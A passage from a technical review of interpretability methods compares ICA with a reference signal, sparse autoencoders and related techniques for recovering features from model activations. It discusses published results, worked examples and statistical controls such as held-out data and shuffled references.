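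The amount of data this takes depends on how varied the environments are. Bi and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to $d^2$ with two environments, $d\log d$ with three and $d$ with four or more. For 4,096 features, these expressions come to about 17 million, 34,000 and 4,096, before multiplying by constants that the theory doesn't specify. The sample sizes they prove sufficient are larger. With four environments and evenly spread signatures, the sufficient number grows as $d^{5/3}$, which comes to about a million for 4,096 features.

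Adding environments doesn't help if they all differ in the same way. In simulations with eight environments whose signatures lay along a line, the average error rose from 0.055 with 8 features to 0.68 with 256, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. When the signatures varied in three or more directions, the error barely changed. Eight kinds of text that differ only in formality might therefore be little better than two.

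Bi and colleagues split the people in a brain-scan study into two groups of 400 and compared the components from each. The average disagreement was 0.72, six times the 0.12 that the theory predicted. The theory assumes independent sources, which may not be true of the brain, and the algorithm had also stopped before it fully converged.

#### Pairs of inputs

Pairs of texts can help with correlated features. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder on the differences between the activations of two texts. Anything the two texts share cancels out. The autoencoder has to reconstruct each difference from as few changed features as possible, and it needs no labels showing which features changed.

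Let $V$ be the set of features that differ in at least some pairs. Joshi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the directions of all the features in $V$, up to order and scale, if:

- the activations are a linear function of the features
- the directions of the features in $V$ are linearly independent, so $V$ has no more features than the layer has dimensions
- the changes are varied enough to span every combination of the features in $V$
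- for each feature in $V$, the pairs in which it stays the same include changes to every other feature in $V$, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously

The limit on the number of changes must also match the true average. The pairs must differ in which features change, but no pair has to isolate a single feature, and the features may be correlated. With three features, it is enough for some pairs to change features 1 and 2, some to change 2 and 3, and some to change 1 and 3. The condition fails if 1 and 2 always change together.

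The second condition explains how the method can work despite superposition. A layer may represent far more features than it has dimensions, but the condition concerns only those that change within pairs. Joshi and colleagues suggest that in practice an investigator could pair any two texts from a dataset. Then nearly every feature would change in some pair, and with superposition $V$ would be too large for the theorem to apply.

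Their experiments scored each method by the average correlation between its components and concept labels, after matching components to concepts. On word pairs with correlated concepts, the new autoencoder scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a public SAE and 0.77 for a linear probe trained on labels. On the four real datasets the probe did better every time:

| Dataset | Autoencoder trained on pairs | Public SAE | Linear probe |
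|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Flattery | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The probe has an advantage on this measure because it trains on labels for the concept being scored. But scores of 0.62 and 0.71 are still far from the full recovery that the theorem guarantees when its conditions hold. The order of the components was also undetermined, so to steer the gender of pronouns in generated text, Joshi and colleagues chose the component that correlated most strongly with gender labels.

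#### Nonlinear mixing

If the activations are an unknown nonlinear function of the features, $x = f(s)$, independence is no longer enough to identify the features, even when they are non-Gaussian, because infinitely many sets of independent components can fit the same data. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, describes how Hyvärinen and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 by adding an auxiliary variable, such as a class label or a time segment. If the features are independent given this variable, and their distributions change enough with it, they can be identified up to their order and a separate transformation of each one.

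Such a transformation affects more than the scale. The method might recover the cube of rudeness, which ranks texts correctly but exaggerates the differences at the extremes, or it could reverse the ranking. The investigator would need ratings to restore the units and the sign. An auxiliary variable also differs from a reference, since it has to affect many features in different ways, whereas an ideal reference is related to only one.

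Jiang derives how much data this should take and predicts that quadrupling the data halves the error. In simulations with 15 configurations, the error barely fell as the data grew, even in the best one. Jiang attributes this to the difficulty of training neural networks, but until someone observes the predicted rate, the formula is a poor guide to how many labels to collect.

*Discovery of Single Independent Latent Variable* (Shaham, Svirsky and colleagues, 2022) studies the opposite arrangement, where the reference measures everything except the target. The data are $x = f(s, t)$, where $t$ is observed, $s$ is hidden and the two are independent. One application is recovering a baby's heartbeat using a separate recording of the mother's. An encoder computes a code from $x$, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from the code and $t$. A second network is trained to predict $t$ from the code, while the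 encoder is trained to make this impossible. Shaham and colleagues argue that the code contains exactly the information in $s$ if $f$ is invertible, reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of $t$.

These conditions are not quite sufficient. For example, let $s$ be sentiment, with positive and negative values equally likely, and let $t$ be 1 for reviews and 0 for other texts. Suppose the code equals $s$ for reviews and $-s$ for everything else. The code is independent of $t$, and the decoder can restore the sign because it receives $t$. But we can't tell from the code alone whether a text is positive. The conditions guarantee only that the code and $t$ together determine $s$, so the sign of the feature could depend on the type of text.

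To extract a single feature from a language model's activation, the method would also require measurements of everything else in that activation. It would be more useful for removing one known influence, such as the language of a text, and keeping the rest.

### Does a reference only move the ambiguity?

A sceptic could object that a reference only moves the ambiguity from the choice of a component to the choice of a reference. For any unit vector $q$ in the whitened space, the reference $r = q^\top z$ selects $q$ perfectly. Every direction is therefore the right answer for some reference, so the result reflects only the investigator's choice of reference.

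For Gaussian features the objection is correct. Changing the reference's correlations with the features changes the recovered direction unless all the correlations are scaled equally, and the activations provide no basis for preferring one direction over another.

For non-Gaussian features, the reference selects which feature ICA-R finds, and the activations determine that feature's direction. In the ideal case of independent features with equal kurtosis, ICA-R ends at the feature that correlates most strongly with the reference. Human labels for French and the output of a language-detection program might have quite different errors, but both would lead to exactly the same direction as long as each correlates most strongly with the French feature. With 4,096 features, the reference only has to select one of 8,192 possibilities (each feature with either sign), which takes 13 bits of information.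 Specifying the direction without the activations would take 4,095 continuous numbers. Unequal kurtosis makes the selection less reliable, but the reference still only has to select from the same possibilities.

Using a reference still leaves a choice about how to define the feature, but that choice is explicit in the labelling instructions, which people can debate and rewrite if necessary. Two SAE runs can return different dictionaries because of their random starting weights, which provide no basis for preferring one definition of French over another. Methods without a reference also depend on choices, such as dictionary size or the assumption of independence, and these affect every component at once.

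An investigator can also vary the reference and measure the effect. Suppose that recipes contaminate the human labels for French and place names contaminate the language detector, so that the two regression outputs are

$$0.6s_1 + 0.3s_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6s_1 + 0.3s_3$$

The outputs from the two references correlate at 0.8. If the references are equally good and have no contamination in common, each output's correlation with the target is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. The investigator can therefore estimate the outputs' accuracy without observing the target. Averaging the outputs raises the correlation with the target to 0.94, because it preserves the part they share and partly cancels the contamination.

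But if recipes contaminate both references equally, the outputs agree perfectly and the estimate is 1, even though the true figure is still 0.89. Agreement between references is informative only to the extent that their errors differ. A human label and a program are therefore a better pair than two annotators who follow the same instructions.

A test set that varies the suspected features independently can expose shared contamination. In this example it would contain French recipes, French news, English recipes and English news. If the output measures only French, English recipes should score no higher than English news. If the output is contaminated, they would score higher. The gap would be about half the gap between the scores of French news and English news, provided the two features vary by similar amounts.

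Two references can disagree without either being wrong. If one group of annotators counts sarcasm as rude and another counts only insults, their labels may lead to two different directions, and both may be accurate. More activations would not show which direction represents rudeness, so the investigator has to decide which property to look for.

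## How the methods compare when the feature is known

No published study appears to compare ICA-R with SAEs or ordinary ICA on network activations. The closest evidence comes from experiments on features that researchers labelled or built into the data. Because researchers know these features in advance, they can check whether a method found the right one, which they couldn't tell from a convincing description of a component.

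### Labelled concepts

The AxBench benchmark (Wu et al., January 2025) scores methods on detecting a concept in text and on steering a model towards it, one concept at a time. Results from this and similar benchmarks suggest that SAEs generally do worse than probes and differences of means, according to *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025).

A low steering score may partly reflect how the SAE latent was chosen. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) later found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output, so a latent chosen for its correlation with a label may be the wrong one to steer with.

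Mueller and colleagues tested several concepts together. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar that sets each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could make two concepts correlate, such as positive sentiment and science, by repeating some sentences more often. They trained linear probes and several types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They scored each method by the correlation between each concept and its best-matching latent or probe output, averaged over the concepts.

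Probes beat SAEs, generally by a wide margin, until the correlation between the two properties reached about 0.9. Mueller and colleagues conclude that anyone who knows which concept to look for should use a supervised method. Among the unsupervised methods, the autoencoder that Joshi and colleagues train on pairs of texts was the best or close to it. Its score stayed level even when positive sentiment and science always occurred together. This result is hard to interpret because nothing in such data could separate the two.

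Splitting explains much of the SAEs' deficit. Most latents followed a single concept, but each concept was spread over several latents, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them for its best accuracy. A score based on the single best latent penalizes splitting heavily, as in the earlier example of French split over four latents.

Mueller and colleagues then steered with the best latent for each concept by setting it to five times its highest normal value. They used probes on the model's final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every property changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target by the total change in all unrelated properties. The table gives the averages for training data with little correlation between concepts.

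| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK SAE | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Autoencoder trained on pairs | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The four concepts have 11 values between them, so seven to nine are unrelated to any given target. A selectivity of 0.84 means each unrelated value moved roughly 15% as much as the target, and 0.25 means it moved about half as much. The latents looked much more selective when Mueller and colleagues examined only their correlations. Setting a latent to five times its maximum is drastic, though, and may have increased the side effects. These scores also cover only SAEs, so they don't show whether a difference of means would have been more selective.

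Steering with two latents at once changed the log-odds by almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes. This might seem to show that the latents act independently, but it is weak evidence. If the log-odds are a linear function of the activation, $Bx$, then

$$B(x + d_1 + d_2) - Bx = Bd_1 + Bd_2$$

for any two directions, even if $d_1$ changes every concept.

### Planted features

The most direct comparison of FastICA and SAEs uses recommendation systems instead of language models. These systems often summarize each customer's behaviour as a vector, called a user embedding. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) defined 75 types of shopper, such as "dog lover" and "new parent", and gave each of 100,000 artificial customers a weighted mix of two to six types. A language model then wrote a matching purchase history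 for each customer, with 5% to 20% of the orders unrelated to the customer's types.

Every product was converted into a vector, and each customer's embedding was the average of the vectors for their purchases. These embeddings approximately follow the linear mixing model, with the weights as feature values. In a harder version, a transformer trained on the purchase sequences produced the embeddings. The comparison also included K-means, which sorts embeddings into groups and measures how similar each embedding is to the centre of each group.

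| Measure | Embeddings | SAE | FastICA | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types with a recovered direction (cosine of at least 0.7) | Averaged | 100% | 95% | 79% |
| The same | Transformer | 97% | 59% | 52% |
| Cosine between a customer's estimated and true weights | Transformer | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Precision of the best component for each type | Averaged, reduced to 128 dimensions | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

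The SAE recovered more directions, but FastICA was better at picking out the customers of a given type. On the averaged embeddings, FastICA also estimated customers' weights better than the SAE once there were at least 48 dimensions. FastICA is at a disadvantage with fewer dimensions because it can find at most one type per dimension, so in 16 dimensions it could find at most 16 of the 75 types.

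Kozaczuk and colleagues attribute FastICA's high precision to the independence of the planted types. Features in a language model may be less independent, so the test could be too favourable to ICA. However, Liu and Han found ICA competitive with SAEs on language models.

Splitting affected the SAE here too. With 128 dimensions, the median correlation between a latent and its best-matching type was about 0.35. Merging latents with similar directions raised it to about 0.70.

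Kozaczuk and colleagues also found the upper limit for linear methods by fitting the true weights to the embeddings by least squares, which is ordinary regression with an error-free reference for every type. On the transformer embeddings, this regression scored 0.78 for customers' weights, compared with 0.58 for the SAE. The SAE's score also depends on a reference, because the researchers used the true weights to match its 300 latents to the 75 types.

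### Why the rankings change with the measure

Cosine with a true direction, correlation with a true value, success at predicting labels and the effect of an intervention are four different tests. A calculation with the mixing model shows that they can favour different vectors even with unlimited data. Take the two features from earlier, with directions $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the impure reference

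$$r = 0.6s_1 + 0.3s_2 + \text{noise}$$

The table compares three vectors, each used both as a filter and as a direction to add. The last column gives the change in feature 2 when the investigator adds enough of the vector to raise feature 1 by one unit.

| Vector | Cosine with $a_1$ | Correlation with feature 1 | Correlation with the label | Change in feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True direction, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0 |
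| Exact filter, (1, −0.75) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Regression on the label, (0.6, −0.075) | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.67 | −0.14 |

The exact filter recovers feature 1 without error but comes last in the other three columns. Regression predicts the label slightly better (0.671 to 0.669) because it includes some of feature 2, as the label does. Someone choosing by label prediction alone would therefore reject the only filter that recovers the feature correctly.

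A fair comparison therefore uses the conversion by Haufe and colleagues to give each method both a filter and a direction. The methods should be compared by their correlation with the feature's true value if the purpose is monitoring, and by the effect of an intervention if the purpose is steering.

The last column still covers only the features in one layer. If the later layers do not use feature 1, which is possible, adding its direction would not change the output. Only an experiment on the running model can rule this out.

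### Matches that never activate

A latent can also have a high cosine with its feature but never respond to it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network dropped ten features and represented the other 22 well. Bal then trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, a good one with four active latents per input and a deliberately poor one with 13.

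For each feature, Bal found the latent whose direction was closest to parallel, ignoring sign, and counted a cosine of at least 0.90 as a match. Bal then presented each feature on its own and checked whether the matched latent became active. In the good SAE, all 22 features had a match, but two of the matched latents, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never became active in 500 trials.

The cause was superposition. The network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. Since a latent cannot be negative, it responds to only one of the two features. But the latent's direction lies on the same line as both features, so it matches both if the sign of the cosine is ignored.

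All five inactive matches in Bal's final audit, two in the good SAE and three in the poor one, arose this way. Their signed cosines were close to −1, so keeping the sign would have ruled them all out. Choosing latents by their correlation with a reference would also have avoided the mistake, because a latent that stays at zero when the feature appears cannot correlate positively with it.

The same latents worked well for steering, so a latent that is useless for monitoring a feature can still be good for changing it. When Bal pushed the activation opposite to the latent's direction, the missing feature rose 143 to 310 times as much as the other features changed on average.

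In Bal's original experiment, 17 of all 22 features (77%) had inactive matches in the poor SAE, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as past the cosine threshold. The abstract instead describes this figure as up to 77% of the features past the threshold. After Bal made the training reproducible and ran it again, 18 features passed the threshold, and three of them (17%) had inactive matches. The two runs are not close replications, since the poor SAE matched about a tenth of the features in the original experiment and 82% in the new one.

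Bal also audited a public SAE for GPT-2. The audit had no known features to compare with, so for each of 83 concepts it used the difference of means between eight prompts with the concept and eight without it. Only seven concepts passed, even after Bal lowered the cosine threshold to 0.5, and the latent for one of the seven never became active. One in seven is compatible with a true rate of inactive latents anywhere from under 1% to 58%.

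One latent was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with a positive cosine for some and a negative one for others. Bal suggests that the dictionary may have too few separate directions, but does not settle on a cause. Noise could also explain the result, because averages of eight prompts are imprecise and their errors are largest along the directions in which activations vary most. Unrelated concepts could therefore end up close to the same latent, with either sign.

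### Removing the same feature from two SAEs

If two SAEs have learned the same feature, removing it through either one should change the network's output in the same way. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this on two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. Li then sampled 128 latents from each SAE and paired each latent with its match in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per combination.

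Li subtracted a latent's contribution from the activations, ran the rest of the network and recorded the change in the output. A pair of latents passed if their changes differed by at most half the size of the first latent's change.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all pairs that passed | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Share that passed among pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | 59% | 79% | 89% |
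| Latents that passed with all four other SAEs | 8% | 33% | 58% |

The second row includes only pairs whose encoder filters and decoder directions both have a cosine above 0.7, a criterion similar to the one Paulo and Belrose used to count shared latents. Between 11% and 41% of these pairs still failed.

A formula in Li's paper shows why 0.7 is a loose standard. At the layer where the removal takes place, the squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

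$$1 + q^2 - 2qc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the latents' values across inputs, and $q$ is the size of the second set of values relative to the first. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible result is $1 - (c\rho)^2$. A decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore leaves a difference of at least 51%, even if the two latents have perfectly proportional values. Li's limit of 25% requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87.

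This calculation requires running the network only as far as the edited layer, and it correctly predicted the outcome at the output for about 99% of pairs. The full test is still needed, because one pair differed by 18% at the edited layer but 45% at the output, and the two measurements remained on opposite sides of the limit on a third, independent set of images. The later layers had evidently amplified the difference. Li added this rule after scoring the main comparisons, but it still outperformed a rule based only on cosines on new images and new latents.

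The controls support the positive results. When Li replaced each latent's match with that of another latent chosen at random, none of the 4,608 pairs passed. Li also shuffled an SAE's encoder filters but kept its decoder directions, so the latents in each pair had identical directions but responded to different inputs. None of these 640 pairs passed either, so a shared direction was not enough to pass.

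### Side effects of an intervention

An intervention can fail even when a latent responds to the right inputs, because its direction overlaps with others. Suppose we read each feature by taking the dot product with its own direction, and all the directions have length one. Adding $\delta d_i$ to the activation then changes the reading of feature $j$ by

$$\delta\,(d_i^\top d_j)$$

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) prove in *Superposition Without Interference?* that the smaller the average squared overlap in a dictionary, the tighter the limit on how far an intervention can differ from an ideal one that changes a single feature. By the Welch bound, with $d$ directions in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps of one direction with all the others add up to at least $d/m - 1$ on average. For 65,536 latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, this minimum is about 27. The best possible arrangement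 spreads that total across all the other directions, so a typical pair has an overlap of about 0.02.

Miller and colleagues tested whether smaller overlaps help by fine-tuning an SAE with a penalty on overlap and then adapting Gemma 2 2B to work with it. They replaced the latent for one male first name with the latent for another while the model solved maths problems, in 3,960 combinations of names and problems. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without one. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same.

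The evidence for fewer side effects is weaker. One measure was the share of the original answer that remained, in the same order, after the swap. It was 0.763 without a penalty and 0.773 with the strongest penalty, but 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker ones. The procedure also changes the model, so the results reveal little about how cleanly an investigator could intervene on the original model.

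Overlap between directions matters less when features rarely occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the interference between two latents as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i^\top d_j)\,E[z_iz_j]$$

which combines the overlap with how often and how strongly both are active. Suppose every active latent has a value of 1. Two latents with a cosine of 0.5 that are active together on one input in 10,000 have an interference of 0.00005. A pair with a cosine of only 0.05 that is active together on a tenth of inputs has 0.005, a hundred times as much.

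This measure describes ordinary inputs, but steering creates unusual ones. Adding the first latent's direction changes the reading of its rare companion by half the amount added, no matter how rarely the two occur together in the data. Co-occurrence therefore matters for how well a filter will monitor a feature, but overlap better predicts the side effects of steering.

### Controls for a result based on a reference

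A direction extracted with a reference can match that reference by chance, or because both contain the same unwanted feature. Held-out data and shuffled references test for chance matches, and a second, independent reference tests for a shared unwanted feature.

#### Held-out data

With thousands of dimensions, even meaningless labels are easy to fit. Ordinary regression on $n$ inputs with $p$ dimensions explains about $p/(n-1)$ of the variance of random labels. For 10,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions this is 41%, or a correlation of 0.64 between the filter's output and the labels. On new inputs the correlation would be about zero.

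The new inputs must not be used to choose the layer, the ridge penalty or the ICA-R threshold either. Li's study is a good example. It used 4,000 images for training, 500 for making predictions, 500 for scoring them and another 500 that no earlier step had used. For language models, the data should be split by document, because tokens from the same document resemble each other and having them on both sides of the split would make the test too easy.

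#### Shuffled references

The investigator makes a shuffled reference by assigning the labels to the inputs at random, then repeats the entire procedure with it. The probability that the real reference gets a higher held-out score than all of 19 shuffled ones by chance is at most 1 in 20, or 1 in 100 with 99 shuffles.

This control is particularly important for ICA-R, because the search can find a real feature even when the reference is meaningless. If the features had equal kurtosis, the search would find whichever one happened to correlate most strongly with the labels. The resulting component could be far from Gaussian and easy to describe, but neither property would show that the reference contained any information about the target.

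Complete shuffling doesn't reveal contamination, because it destroys the label's relationship with the distractor as well as with the target. A partial shuffle is more useful for testing a suspected distractor. Shuffling the French labels separately within recipes and within other texts keeps their relationship with recipes but removes any relationship with French that recipes don't explain. If a filter fitted to the shuffled labels predicts them almost as well as the original filter predicts the real ones, the original result probably depends more on recipes than on French.

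#### A second independent reference

Held-out labels from the same source still reward contamination. A second reference with different errors can reverse the ranking. Take the earlier pair of references for French, one contaminated by recipes and the other by place names:

$$r_1 = 0.6s_1 + 0.3s_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad r_2 = 0.6s_1 + 0.3s_3 + \text{noise}$$

where the features are independent with variance one, and so are the references apart from what they share through $s_1$. The investigator fits every filter with $r_1$ and scores its output against both.

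| Output | Correlation with $r_1$ | Correlation with $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Regression blend, $0.6s_1 + 0.3s_2$ | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Pure target, $s_1$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Distractor, $s_2$ | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The blend matches the reference used to fit it better than the pure target does, but it matches the other reference less well. This gives a test of whether ICA-R has improved on regression in a real network, where the true feature values are unknown. If ICA-R has removed the contamination, its output should match the first reference less well than the regression output does, and the second reference better. If ICA-R has extracted the distractor instead, its output should match both references less well than the regression output does.

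The difference on the second reference is small (0.60 compared with 0.54), but the two outputs are so similar that much of their sampling error cancels. If the variables are roughly Gaussian, about 150 inputs with the second label are enough to make the difference twice its standard error. The test fails if the second reference has the same contamination as the first.
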